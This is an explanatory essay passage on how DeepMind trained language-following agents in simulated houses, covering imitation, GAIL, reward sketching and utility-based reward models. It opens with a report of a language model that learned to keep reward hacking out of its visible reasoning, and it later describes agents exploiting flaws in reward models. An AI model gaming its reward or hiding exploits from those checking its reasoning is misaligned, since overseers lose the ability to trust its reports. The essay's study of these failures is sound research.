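This was a small run, not part of any released model, but it shows how training can hide exploits instead of removing them when the agent also produces the evidence its judges rely on. Unlike an Atari agent, whose actions were visible to the person watching the clip, a language model can take a shortcut and leave it out of its reasoning. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure on the reasoning probably taught the model in the first run to stop mentioning it.

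## Why did the interactive agents start from imitation and not from human feedback?

In 2020, another DeepMind team began building agents that do what a person asks in ordinary language, such as putting a toy robot on a bed. The team trained its first two generations of agents to imitate people, and used human judgments only to test them. Human judgments seemed even more necessary here than in Atari, because nobody could write a program to score how well an agent carried out such requests in general. The Atari games did have a score, although the researchers hid it from the agents.

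### The Playroom and the Playhouse

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* uses the Playroom, a simulated L-shaped room whose furniture and toys change at random between episodes. Two players each control a robot that can walk around, pick things up and send typed messages. One player, the *setter*, receives a prompt, for example to ask the other player to lift something, then looks around and makes up a suitable instruction or question. The other player, the *solver*, carries out the instruction or answers the question. The setter ends the episode when the solver has succeeded or clearly failed; otherwise it ends after two minutes.

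The setters came up with 320,144 differently worded messages from only 24 basic prompts, some with an added hint such as to refer to objects by color. Their requests could be ambiguous. In one episode, the setter looked at a red toy airplane and asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver found a blue keyboard there and lifted it instead, which still counted as a success.

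Contractors recorded 610,608 episodes, averaging 55 seconds each. That is a little over one year of play, or about two years if each player's time counts separately, which is probably how the researchers got their figure of two years.

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* introduced the Playhouse a year later. It has several rooms, including a living room, a pantry and a bathroom. Each episode lasts five minutes and contains about four instructions. Setters could also invent tasks more freely, and one setter asked the solver to hit a tennis ball off a stool so that it rolled near a clock. The recordings total 2.94 years of play, nearly three times as much as in the Playroom when both are counted by episode length.

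### How much can a beginner learn from a verdict?

Suppose a person watches each of an agent's attempts and reports only whether it succeeded. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average information in a verdict is at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. An agent that succeeds half the time can get up to 1 bit from each verdict. For an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 tries, the limit is about 0.011 bits, because nearly every verdict is the failure that everyone expected. It would take almost 90 such verdicts to provide as much information as one verdict at even odds.

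The agent would also need about 1,000 attempts before the judge saw a success. Human solvers took 28 seconds per task on average, so at that pace someone would have to watch for nearly eight hours. The Playroom researchers use the same success rate as an example, and add that the problem gets worse as tasks get longer and more complex.

The researchers acknowledge that comparisons can help, since one failed attempt may be better than another, and they cite the 2017 Atari experiments. But they expected an untrained agent to hardly improve for a long time, while people had to judge a great many of its attempts.

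### Where the expert's advantage lies

Their explanation for the plateau is the *performance difference lemma*, a formula for how far an agent falls short of an expert:

V* − V = Σₛ π*(s) Σₐ [π*(a|s) − π(a|s)] Q(s, a)

V* and V are the total rewards that the expert and the agent can expect. π*(s) measures how often the expert visits situation s, and the bracket is the difference between the expert's and the agent's probabilities of choosing action a there. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then acts as it usually does.

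For example, let the task be to walk to a ball and pick it up, with a reward of 1 for success. The expert always does both. The agent walks to the ball with probability 0.1 and, once there, picks it up with probability 0.1, so it succeeds 1 percent of the time and falls short by 0.99. The lemma divides this gap between the two situations:

- At the start, the expert is 0.9 more likely to walk to the ball. Walking there is worth only 0.1 to this agent, because it usually fails to pick up the ball. This contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
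- Beside the ball, the expert is 0.9 more likely to pick it up, which is worth 1. This contributes 0.90.

Most of the gap therefore comes from what the agent does beside the ball, but it gets there in only one attempt out of ten, so it has the least practice at the part it most needs to learn. The course note *Performance Difference Lemma* proves the formula in a similar way, by comparing the two policies one action at a time.

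Demonstrations solved this problem in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent could not learn the value of the key because it never reached the key. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) shows how severe the problem can become. In a chain of 50 situations where two of the three actions lead backward, random play needs on the order of 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. Learning can also make the problem worse. In another example, with two situations, the agent had to visit the second to improve further, but it learned to stay in the first, and the probability of finding it in the second fell from 0.2 to one in ten million.

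Kakade and Langford propose starting the agent from many situations. The Playroom team instead used the lemma to argue for imitation. If the agent acts as the expert does in the situations the expert visits, every bracketed term is zero and the gap disappears. Recordings of people show those situations and what people did in them.

The lemma doesn't prove that learning from feedback alone must fail. In Atari games with frequent points, agents learned from comparisons without demonstrations. The Playroom researchers did not try this with their agents, so their argument against it relies on theory and on how rarely an untrained agent would succeed.

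### Copying people one action at a time

The agents learned mainly by behavioral cloning. At each step of a recording, the network receives what the person had seen so far and assigns a probability to every possible action. The loss is the sum, over all steps, of

−ln π(the person's action | what the person had seen)

If the network gave the person's action a probability of 0.9, the loss for that step is 0.11. If the probability was 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The agent never acts while it learns this way, so it doesn't need a reward or a judge.

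The recordings were difficult to learn from because the people in them did nothing most of the time and rarely spoke. Only about one step in 2,000 contained a message. The researchers shortened long pauses to two steps and spread the words of each message over successive steps.

They also gave the network two extra tasks during training. In one, it predicted whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode, which taught it to connect words with what they refer to. In the other, it predicted whether a given object, such as a yellow duck, was in view. The correct answers for the second task came from the simulator, which tracks where every object is.

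### Why small errors can grow

An agent trained only on recordings of competent people may not learn how to recover from a mistake. If it walks past the table and ends up facing a corner, few recordings show how to get out, so another mistake becomes more likely.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard worst case for imitation. If the agent errs with probability ε in situations that the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes in an episode of T steps. If errors had no lasting effect, the number would be Tε.

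At 15 actions per second, a 28-second task takes 420 actions. If the agent got one action in 1,000 wrong and each mistake affected only that action, it would make an average of 0.42 mistakes per task. If the first mistake made every later action wrong too, an average of about 77 actions per task would be wrong.

Later work suggests that this worst case is less general than it seemed. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied behavioral cloning with the logarithmic loss, the kind used in the Playroom. They proved that the shortfall grows at most in proportion to T if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the network can represent the expert's policy and uses the same policy at every step. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, longer episodes did not make imitation worse.

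This is only partly reassuring for the Playroom, because the experts in those experiments were trained agents, while people act differently from one occasion to the next. Foster and colleagues show that growth with T² is sometimes unavoidable when experts vary, but not when mistakes are easy to recover from.

Ross and colleagues had proposed a remedy called DAgger. The agent acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation the agent reached, and these answers are added to the training data. DAgger worked well in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros. In the Playroom, someone would have had to supply the right mouse movements and key presses for the agent's own episodes, which would be much more work than judging them.

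### A reward for looking human

The Playroom team chose a method that needs no further help from people. It comes from Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) and goes by the initials GAIL. A second network, the *discriminator*, sees short stretches of behavior and learns to tell whether they came from a person or from the agent. It outputs D, the probability that the behavior is human, and the agent receives a reward of

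−ln(1 − D)

at each step. Behavior that the discriminator finds 90 percent likely to be human earns 2.3, and behavior it finds 10 percent likely earns 0.11. The agent trains on this reward by reinforcement learning, while the discriminator keeps training on the agent's latest behavior. If both networks reached their ideal state, the discriminator could no longer tell the two apart.

This can teach an agent to recover from mistakes, because it trains on its own behavior. If it faces a corner and turns back toward the object in the instruction, its view becomes more like what people see, and the reward rises. The Playroom discriminator received the instruction and about one second of video, but not the agent's movements. Behavioral cloning taught the agent to copy people's actions, and the discriminator's reward taught it to reach the kinds of situations people reach. The agent learned to look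 only a short way ahead, because with a γ of 0.9, a reward one second away counted about a fifth as much as an immediate one. In Atari, a reward had to be ten seconds away to be discounted that much.

Unlike a reward model, the discriminator learns from demonstrations instead of judgments of how well the agent did. It rewards behavior that is typical of people, so a common human mistake can earn reward, and an unusually good solution may earn little.

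A discriminator can also rely on irrelevant details, such as the exact color of a few pixels in one recording. To prevent this, the researchers randomly cropped, rotated and shifted its input images and trained it, like the agent, to match images with instructions. In one example, the agent had to put a white robot on a bed, and the reward rose when the agent found the robot and again when it put the robot down. When the researchers changed the robot's color in the instruction to one that was not in the room, the discriminator gave the same video a lower reward.

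GAIL could not replace behavioral cloning. The researchers tested both on the task of putting a named object on a bed, using 40,498 successful human episodes. An agent trained only on the reward from GAIL's discriminator never improved on its random starting point, even with the extra training tasks. An agent trained only with behavioral cloning seemed to put objects on the bed at random. Combining the two methods worked much better, and adding the extra tasks gave the best result. This supports starting with imitation, since the learned reward was of little use to an agent starting from scratch. The evidence is indirect, though, because the reward came from a discriminator rather than from people's judgments.

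### Results in the Playroom

For the full range of tasks, one network learned to play both setter and solver. During reinforcement learning, one copy gave instructions, another tried to carry them out, and the discriminator supplied the reward. At first the setter's instructions were often impossible to follow, so in half of the episodes the researchers recreated a recorded room and replayed what the human setter had done there.

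To test the agents, people watched videos of them responding to recorded instructions and decided whether each attempt had succeeded. The team also wrote six automatic tests with fixed rules for success. The table shows the share of successes in the human ratings and in three of these tests:

| Solver | Human ratings | Lift an object | Put one object near another | Count objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
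| Behavioral cloning without vision | 2% | 0% | 2% | 28% |
| Behavioral cloning | 20% | 13% | 14% | 27% |
| With the extra training tasks | 37% | 55% | 19% | 34% |
| With GAIL as well | 47% | 76% | 32% | 32% |
| With replayed setters as well | 57% | 79% | 37% | 28% |
| People | Over 90% | 93% | 65% | 85% |

Each addition raised the human ratings substantially, by enough to take seriously even though the team trained each version only twice and kept the run that did better on the automatic tests. When people gave the best agent instructions live, it succeeded 59 percent of the time. At that rate, a judgment of success or failure can carry 0.98 bits of information, out of a maximum of 1, so people could now usefully judge the agent.

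GAIL mostly improved movement. None of the methods taught the agents to count. The best agent did no better at counting than the blind agent, which can do fairly well by guessing because zero, one and two are the most common answers.

People scored low at putting objects near each other mainly because the test required the objects to be within one meter of each other. The players did not always share this definition of "near", and they got no feedback on whether they had succeeded.

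Agents trained with GAIL did best at the tasks, but on recordings kept out of training they predicted human movements less accurately than agents trained without it. A task can be done with several different movements, so an agent may succeed without matching the person in the recording.

The agents could also combine what they had learned. The researchers removed all 23,000 episodes in which an orange duck was present, but kept episodes with other ducks and other orange objects. An agent trained on the rest could lift an orange duck or name its color almost as well as one trained on everything. Performance on the automatic tests rose by about the same amount each time the number of episodes doubled.

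### Could a model learn to judge the agents?

The ratings were fairly consistent. When several people judged the same episode of human play, about 88 to 92 percent of verdicts matched the majority. The researchers had first asked raters to draw a curve of the player's progress over time, as in DeepMind's robot experiments. This took too long, and the curves were hard to keep consistent across raters and tasks, so the researchers settled for a yes-or-no verdict and a mark at the moment of success.

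They then trained a network to predict these verdicts from 32 frames of video and the instruction. All of its training episodes showed people following instructions, and 93 percent of those episodes were successful. The researchers averaged its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so that guessing or always predicting success would score 50 percent. The network scored 82 percent on human episodes but only 62 percent on those of the best agent. Additional human raters scored about 90 percent.

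The predictions were much better when the researchers compared whole agents. The agents' predicted success rates closely followed the rates that people gave them, with an R² of 0.923, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Errors on single episodes largely cancel out when averaged over many.

Such a model is useful for choosing between agents, but this does not make it a good reward. Reinforcement learning relies on the reward for each attempt, so an agent could have exploited the model's errors, as agents did with the frozen reward models in Atari. The model also had few failures to learn from, all of them by humans. The team mentioned training agents directly on such a model as a future possibility.

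### A simpler imitator in a larger house

The 2021 agent, MIA (Multimodal Interactive Agent), did not use GAIL. It learned by behavioral cloning and one extra task, matching images with language, and used no hidden information from the simulator. It also used a more detailed representation of each image. It processed only one image every eight steps and planned eight steps of movement at a time.

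The researchers removed these parts one at a time, and every removal made the agent worse. They were unsure why planning several steps together helped. One possibility is that consecutive images are nearly identical, which makes it hard to learn why a person acted at one moment and not the next.

When trained on the old Playroom data, MIA beat the 2020 agent that used behavioral cloning and both extra tasks by 20 percent on average in the automatic tests. Much of the progress therefore came from a better network, not only from more data. The comparison doesn't show whether adding GAIL would have improved MIA further.

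The paper gives two different success rates for MIA with live human setters. The abstract reports 75 percent, while the results section reports over 70 percent and describes this as 75 percent of the human level. The second version is more plausible. If people succeeded about 93 percent of the time, as they did when following instructions in the Playroom, 75 percent of that would be about 70 percent. The setters were not trying to make the agent fail, so the figure is little evidence of how it would handle deliberately difficult requests.

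MIA was best at going to places and lifting things, and weaker at counting and at placing objects relative to each other. Its low score for naming colors was partly due to the test, since people may call the same object blue, light blue or cyan. For counting, correcting the scoring rule afterward could change the result by as much as 30 percent. The researchers warned that an agent trained with such rules as rewards would behave less naturally.

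As in 2020, predicting people better did not always mean performing better. People always rated MIA lower when the team stopped training at the point where it best predicted unseen recordings than when training ran longer. Larger networks and more data both improved the ratings.

MIA could not use words it had never encountered, but it learned them quickly. The researchers kept training it on the old recordings plus new ones in which people handled a drum. With less than 12 hours of new play, MIA reached its best performance at lifting drums and naming their color. It needed only about an hour of new play to learn the verb "clear", as in clearing a table, which it had been unable to do at all before.

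### What imitation could not teach

Behavioral cloning trains an agent to copy everything in the recordings. The Playroom recordings contained misspellings, clumsy movements and lapses of attention, and neither the cloning loss nor the discriminator marked these as mistakes. The Atari agents had the same problem in Enduro, where continuing to imitate a mediocre player held them back.

The researchers therefore saw human feedback as the next step, needed to correct what the agents had copied through imitation. The best 2020 agent was a promising candidate for this because even when it failed, it often did something close to what the setter had asked for. In 2021 the team again put off learning from rewards and gave another reason for building a capable imitator first: people would be more willing to keep interacting with an agent that already showed some understanding.

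## How can people's marks on a long episode be turned into a reward?

By the end of 2021, the simulated-house team had an agent that people could usefully judge, but the Atari method of comparing clips was poorly suited to its episodes. In one five-minute episode, a setter might ask for a row of yellow fruit in the living room, and in another, ask about the color of a bed and then request a tower in the pantry. The rooms, tasks and conversations differ, so it is hard to say in which episode the agent did better. The Atari contractors also compared clips with different starting points, but the game and its goal were always the same.

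A setter could try to repeat an interaction from the same arrangement of rooms and objects. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that this is tedious with a real robot, because someone has to put everything back after each attempt. Even from the same start, two long conversations soon diverge.

DeepMind researchers developed two methods in which people judge different moments of the same episode instead of comparing episodes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this inter-temporal feedback. The robot team had people draw curves of progress, and the simulated-house team had them mark single moments.

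### Reward sketching on a robot arm

Cabi and colleagues worked with a robot arm above a small basket of objects. An annotator labels a recording by moving back and forth through the video and drawing a curve with the mouse. The curve's height, from 0 to 1, shows the robot's progress toward completing the task, and a green band at the top marks the range for frames where it has succeeded. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

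Annotators largely agreed on which moments in an episode were better, but often used different scales. The reward model therefore learned from pairs of frames in the same episode instead of copying the curve. If the sketch rated one frame more than 0.2 above another, the model had to rate it at least 0.1 higher. The loss was the shortfall:

loss = max(0, r(worse frame) − r(better frame) + 0.1)

If the model gave the better frame a reward of 0.50 and the worse one 0.45, the loss was 0.05. A second loss term, with ten times the weight, pushed the reward to at least 0.9 for successful frames and at most 0.7 for all others.

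The trained reward model then assigned rewards to every stored episode, including recordings of other tasks and of the robot moving at random. People sketched 894 episodes for lifting a green object and 1,201 for stacking it on a red one. The stored data for these tasks contained about 37,900 episodes, or 193 hours, so people labeled 2 to 3 percent of the episodes for each task. The agents learned entirely from stored data.

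The robot lifted ordinary blocks in 80 percent of attempts and stacked them in 60 percent. With green objects it had never encountered, it succeeded at lifting in 50 percent and at stacking in 40 percent. These are rough estimates, since each condition had only ten starting arrangements. The robot also lifted a cloth in 74 percent of 50 attempts. Reusing old recordings was essential, because agents trained only on episodes recorded for the task failed almost every time.

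Early reward models gave high rewards to some unwanted behaviors, which the researchers called "delusions", and the agents exploited them. An annotator then sketched episodes that showed the delusion, and the researchers retrained the reward model and the agent. They typically repeated this process two or three times. People could choose the relevant episodes to sketch, whereas in Atari they labeled an exploit only if it turned up in a random sample of clips.

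The researchers also trained a reward model and a policy at the same time for plugging a USB key into a computer. They started with 100 sketched demonstrations and added about 65 more sketches during training. Within eight hours, the robot succeeded more than 80 percent of the time.

Sketching works only when people can reliably tell which of two moments is further along in the task. Cabi and colleagues note that this is hard when speed matters or when movements repeat, as in walking. The simulated-house team had already stopped using sketched curves in the Playroom, and in 2022 it simplified the work further by having people just click on moments.

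### Five million marks

Raters watched recorded episodes from the solver's viewpoint and marked moments of progress or regress. They gave a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or got closer to completing it, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant to the instruction.

For example, if the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, the solver earned positive marks for picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf. It earned negative marks for picking up something else, wandering into another room or putting the duck in the wrong place. It also earned them for knocking over other objects, even though the instruction didn't mention those objects, so the marks could discourage side effects that a setter would not think to rule out.

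Raters also judged each thing the solver said. They gave positive marks to correct, relevant answers and to useful questions, such as asking which of two balls the setter meant.

The team collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, an average of 14 per episode, or about one every 21 seconds. The total is 750 times the largest label budget for one Atari game, though the marks cover a far wider range of tasks. Most episodes had only one rater.

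Some episodes showed two people playing together, which gave the model long stretches of good behavior. Others showed a person giving instructions to the imitation agent. In a third kind, which often contained a mistake followed by its correction, a second person watched the agent, took control when it was failing, completed the task and handed control back. This variety was useful because the network that predicted success in the Playroom had learned from very few failures, all of them by people.

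A takeover can provide feedback without any marks. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) treats a robot's behavior as getting steadily worse before a person intervenes, and trains on the resulting preferences for earlier moments over later ones. Since a robot may do well at first and then go wrong, the paper also proposes a version in which the behavior improves to a peak before declining.

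Annotators can mark recordings faster than they can score them numerically. In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 12 annotators label 100 recordings of robot tasks. Scoring progress with numbers took 2.6 minutes per minute of video, while marking where subtasks ended and where the robot performed badly or lost progress took 1.5. Reviewers accepted 90 percent of the marked recordings without revision, compared with 76 percent of the scored ones. Acceptance meant that annotators had followed the labeling rules, so these percentages don't measure how accurately they judged progress.

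### From marks to utilities

The 2022 reward model is called the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry (IBT) model. At each moment, it receives everything the solver has seen and read since the episode began and outputs one number, the *utility* U, which represents how well the episode is going so far.

A positive mark counts as a preference for the moment after it over the moment before it, and a negative mark counts as the opposite preference. The model uses the Bradley-Terry formula from the Atari experiments, with the utilities of two moments in place of the total rewards of two clips.

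During training, the algorithm goes through pairs of moments from the same episode. If U₁ is the utility at the earlier moment and U₂ the utility at the later one, the loss depends on the marks between them:

- **Only positive marks:** −ln σ(U₂ − U₁)
- **Only negative marks:** −ln σ(U₁ − U₂)
- **No marks:** C × (U₂ − U₁)²
- **Both positive and negative marks:** the algorithm skips the pair.

Here the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in utility into a probability, and the constant C sets the weight of unmarked stretches.

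Suppose the model gives a utility of 0.5 just before the solver picks up the duck and 1.5 just after. If the rater marked the pickup as positive, the loss is −ln σ(1), or 0.31. The model already ranks the two moments correctly, so training widens the gap only slightly. If the rater marked it as negative, perhaps because the setter had asked for a different duck, the loss is −ln σ(−1), or 1.31, and training narrows the gap almost three times as strongly as it widened it in the first case. If the rater made no mark, the loss is C, and training also moves the utilities closer together.

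These formulas come from the algorithm in the paper's appendix. The equation in the main text has a different sign. Maximizing it would train the model to rank the wrong moment higher. Minimizing it would rank the moments correctly but have the strongest effect on pairs the model already ranked correctly, so the gaps between their scores would keep growing.

A single mark can label many pairs. If a positive mark falls in the middle of 100 otherwise unmarked moments, each of the 50 moments before it forms a pair with each of the 50 after it, which gives 2,500 pairs. These pairs all repeat the same judgment, so they provide less information than 2,500 separate judgments would, but they train the model to treat the improvement as lasting beyond the instant of the click.

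The term for unmarked stretches helps the model learn when the improvement happened. The same 100 moments also form 2,450 pairs with no mark between them, and training on these pairs pushes the utility to stay level on each side of the mark. A sudden rise at the mark is the easiest way to fit all the pairs.

However, a missing mark can mean either that the solver did nothing useful or that the rater didn't bother to mark a small improvement, such as a few steps toward the duck. The model learns to treat both cases as no change, so an agent may get little reward for moving toward the duck.

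*ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this ambiguity by having people label intervals of robot video as progressing, regressing or stagnant. A model trained on these labels estimates progress throughout each recording, and the robot then learns by imitating the recordings, with more weight on the stretches that show the most progress. Trained this way, it folded towels successfully in 99.4 percent of attempts. This suggests that simple judgments of progress can also train real robots, though the evidence comes from only one task.

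### How much does a mistake undo?

The algorithm skips pairs of moments with both kinds of marks between them, so it never directly compares some moments. Suppose the solver picks up the duck and then drops it. The marks show that the utility should rise and then fall, but no pair compares the moment before the pickup with the moment after the drop, so the marks don't show whether the solver is back where it started. The network may still work this out because the two scenes look similar, but the loss doesn't require it to.

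Cao and colleagues show why this matters with the example of a robot assembling a model airplane. The robot has finished six of the nine subtasks when it drops the screw it is inserting. If a method simply adds up positive and negative changes over time, its progress estimate falls only slowly after the drop, even though the robot has lost all its progress on inserting the screw. If the robot then struggled for long enough, the estimate could fall below the level for six finished subtasks.

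They reset progress on the current subtask to zero but keep the credit for finished ones. This requires a list of subtasks in advance. Setters in the simulated house made up their own tasks, so the IBT model had no such list. It had to learn from the marks and the scenes how far a mistake set the agent back.

### Building the reward model

The reward model has the same network design as the agent. One part processes images, another combines them with the words, and a memory keeps track of what has happened so far. A small additional part outputs the utility.

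The reward model starts from the imitation agent's weights. Its training combines the loss on the marks with the agent's two losses, for behavioral cloning and for matching images with language. The three losses count equally, and the researchers found that the added objectives improved the reward model. In 2018, by contrast, copying weights from the Atari agent to its reward model had made training unstable. One difference is that the 2022 network had already learned from years of human play before it was trained on any marks, while the Atari networks had much less to learn from.

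The team also created artificial examples of wrong behavior by altering each episode with a probability of about one in three. They replaced either the setter's instruction with one from another episode or the solver's words with an unrelated remark. For example, a video of someone correctly lifting a duck might be paired with a request to count the chairs.

These examples probably stopped the model from ignoring the instruction. People usually pick up the object that the setter asked for, so a model trained only on real episodes could learn that picking up any object is good. Replacing the instruction occasionally produces a false example, when the solver's behavior happens to fit the new instruction, but the researchers say this was rare.

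In examples from episodes kept out of training, the rewards mostly changed when people thought they should. After a setter asked for a row of yellow fruit, the reward was positive when the agent picked up or put down a yellow fruit and negative when it grabbed a red one. When the researchers replaced the agent's correct answers to questions with wrong ones, the reward turned negative, though less so for plausible answers than for nonsense. These examples show that the model could evaluate both actions and speech, but they don't show how often it was right.

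### From utility to reward

The team wanted the agent to increase the utility as much as possible over an episode. Rewarding it only at the end would make it hard to learn which of its actions had helped, so the agent receives the change in utility at each step:

rₜ = U(t + 1) − U(t)

Adding up the rewards for an episode of T steps gives

[U(1) − U(0)] + [U(2) − U(1)] + … + [U(T) − U(T − 1)] = U(T) − U(0)

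When the rewards are added up, every utility between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. For example, the utility might go from 0 to 1 when the solver picks up the duck, fall to 0.4 when the solver drops it, return to 1 when the solver picks it up again and reach 2 when the duck is on the shelf. The rewards are 1, −0.6, 0.6 and 1, which add up to 2.

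This design guards against a problem from the Atari experiments, where agents repeated useless behavior because each repetition earned a reward. If the utility returns to the same level whenever the duck is back on the floor, picking it up and dropping it again earns no net reward.

The protection is incomplete because the utility depends on the whole history of the episode, not just on where things are now. If dropping an object lowers the utility by less than picking it up raised it, the agent can gain by repeating the two actions. The algorithm skips the pairs that would correct this most directly.

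### What discounting does to the sum

The cancellation is exact only if all rewards count equally. The team used a discount factor, γ, of 0.96, so each step's reward counts 4 percent less than the one before it. A utility in the middle of the episode now enters the sum with slightly more weight as a gain than as a loss. In a long episode, the discounted total is approximately

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ≈ 0.04 × [U(1) + 0.96 U(2) + 0.96² U(3) + …] − U(0)

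The weights 0.04, 0.04 × 0.96 and so on add up to almost 1. The agent therefore maximizes a weighted average of future utilities instead of the utility at the end of the episode. It does best by raising the utility soon and keeping it high.

With a discount factor of 0.96, researchers would call the horizon about 25 steps, because 1 / (1 − 0.96) = 25. The first 25 steps have about 64 percent of the total weight. A step is one decision by the agent. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* reports that the agent received 3.75 new images per second and, after each one, chose its movements until the next, so 25 steps last about seven seconds. A reward 30 seconds away counts only about 1 percent as much as an immediate one, but people's interactions in the Playhouse took an average of 39 seconds per instruction.

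A small change to the reward would make the cancellation exact again. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) describes a method called *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It puts the discount inside the difference:

γU(t + 1) − U(t)

The discounted sum is then γᵀU(T) − U(0), regardless of what happens in between. Researchers normally add this quantity to an existing reward. In a long episode γᵀ is close to 0, so every policy receives the same total addition and the best policy stays the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, for the same reason, no policy can gain by going in circles. *Event2Reward* (2026) uses a learned estimate of a robot's progress in this way.

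Potential shaping would not have worked as the only reward in the simulated house. A five-minute episode has 1,125 steps, and 0.96 to the power of 1,125 is practically zero. Every policy would therefore earn the same total, −U(0), and the reward would not favor good behavior. The 2022 reward gives the agent something to maximize because its terms don't fully cancel.

However, errors in the utilities can change which behavior is best. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robo-Dopamine* that carelessly added progress rewards can lead a robot to favor intermediate steps over completing its task. They use potential shaping to avoid this, but their robots also have a separate reward for the task itself.

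### Predicting the marks directly

The researchers also tried a reward model that predicts the marks themselves. At each step, it estimates the probabilities of a positive mark, a negative mark and no mark. The model is *autoregressive*, meaning that its estimates depend on the marks that came before. During the agent's training, the model draws one of these outcomes at random according to their probabilities, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for a positive mark, −1 for a negative mark or 0 for no mark.

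Agents trained with the autoregressive model did better than the imitation agent but significantly worse than those trained with the IBT model. The researchers didn't test why, but the timing of marks is a likely reason. With 14 marks in 1,125 steps, about 99 percent of steps have no mark, and raters don't all click at the same moment. An autoregressive model must predict the step at which someone would click. If it predicts the click one second too late, it is wrong both at the step with the click and at the step where it predicted one. The same delay affects the IBT model much less, because most pairs of moments around the mark are still in the right order.

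Drawing marks at random also adds noise. The agent can do the same thing twice and be rewarded only once, so it needs more attempts to learn whether the action was good. The IBT model gives the same reward whenever the episode has gone the same way.

### Practicing with a recorded setter

An agent learning by trial and error needs someone to give it instructions. The researchers judged that reinforcement learning was too unstable and needed too much practice for people to give those instructions live. They mainly used *setter-replay*, which the Playroom team had used in half of its training episodes. The program picks a recorded episode, recreates the house as it was at the start and replays the human setter's actions step by step. The agent takes the solver's place and can act freely, and the reward model scores what it does.

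Setter-replay gives the agent real human instructions, but the recorded setter can't react to the agent. If the agent asks which ball the setter meant, it gets no answer unless the recording happens to contain a suitable reply. Raters had given positive marks for useful questions, so the reward model may reward the agent for asking, but the agent can't learn to use the answer.

The timing can also be wrong. The recorded setter waited for the original solver to finish before giving the next instruction, but the replay gives it at the same time even if the agent is still busy. Tasks that need the setter's cooperation, such as handing over an object, are even harder, because the recorded setter reaches out to where the original solver stood. And the agent can practice only with instructions that people had already given.

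To get around these limits, the researchers trained a second agent to imitate human setters. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) includes a video of such an agent giving tasks to a solver. A useful setter agent must make requests that are coherent, possible in the current house, and varied enough to teach the solver something new.

Solvers trained with artificial setters did as well in live interactions as those trained with setter-replay, but worse on instructions that people had designed to be difficult. The researchers suspected the difficulty was responsible, so they tested both kinds of solver on easier instructions, and the two kinds did equally well. Artificial setters probably gave too few demanding tasks, because they had learned to imitate what people usually ask.

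### Training the BC+RL agent

The BC+RL agent (behavioral cloning plus reinforcement learning) began as a copy of the imitation agent. It then learned from the reward model while continuing to learn by behavioral cloning. DeepMind explains that imitation treats every moment of an interaction as equally important, while success often depends on a few key decisions. The reward model was meant to focus the agent's learning on those decisions.

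The researchers added a part to the network that predicts how much discounted reward the agent will earn from its current situation. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than predicted. The training algorithm, V-trace, also corrects for experience that many computers collect with slightly outdated copies of the agent.

Each batch combined 96 stretches of human recordings with 96 stretches of setter-replay. A stretch lasted 50 steps, or about 13 seconds. The total loss was a weighted sum:

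| What the loss trains | Weight |
|---|---|
| Imitating people's movements | 1 |
| Imitating what people say | 5 |
| Matching images with language | 1 |
| Earning reward through movement | 0.5 |
| Earning reward through speech | 0.1 |
| Predicting future reward | 1 |
| Staying close to the imitation agent in when to speak | 0.001 |

Imitation has twice the weight of reinforcement learning for movement and 50 times the weight for speech. The losses are on different scales, so these ratios don't measure how much each loss affected the agent. But they suggest that the reward model could change the agent's speech less than its movement.

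The last loss is a KL penalty like the one used for language models, but the researchers found that only the decision of when to speak needed it. Without it, this decision presumably drifted too far from human habits, though they don't say whether the agent talked too much or too little.

Continued imitation probably also protected the agent against reward hacking. The reward model was frozen, as in the Atari runs that ended in reward hacking, but the imitation losses kept pulling the agent back toward behavior that people had demonstrated, and the reward model had been trained on many marked examples of such behavior. Imitation alone doesn't guarantee this protection, however. The Atari agents with demonstrations had a similar constraint, but they still exploited a frozen reward model in three games, including the two that depended most on demonstrations.

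### Why the method is short-sighted

The researchers warn that their method may produce agents that neglect long-term consequences, because raters tend to mark what is easy to judge at the moment it happens. An action that usually counts as a mistake will get negative marks even when it is the only way to reach the goal, and the agent may then avoid it.

Suppose a setter asks for a tower with the largest block at the bottom, and the agent has already stacked two small blocks. To succeed, it has to take them down first. A rater who looks at that moment alone might mark it as regress, because the tower is getting smaller. A rater who recognizes the plan may mark it as progress, but recognizing it requires looking ahead in the recording or guessing what the agent is trying to do.

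Discounting makes the problem worse, even if the utilities are correct. If taking down the blocks lowers the utility by 1 and rebuilding the tower later raises it by 2, the agent gains overall. But with a discount of 0.96, the gain outweighs the loss only if it comes within about 17 steps, or 4.5 seconds. If rebuilding takes ten seconds, the agent gets more reward by leaving the wrong tower standing.

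A discount factor closer to 1 would reduce this second problem. At 0.99, the value the Atari agents used, the gain could arrive as many as 69 steps later, or about 18 seconds. But the agent would have more trouble learning which of its earlier actions had earned the reward. The researchers don't report how other values performed.

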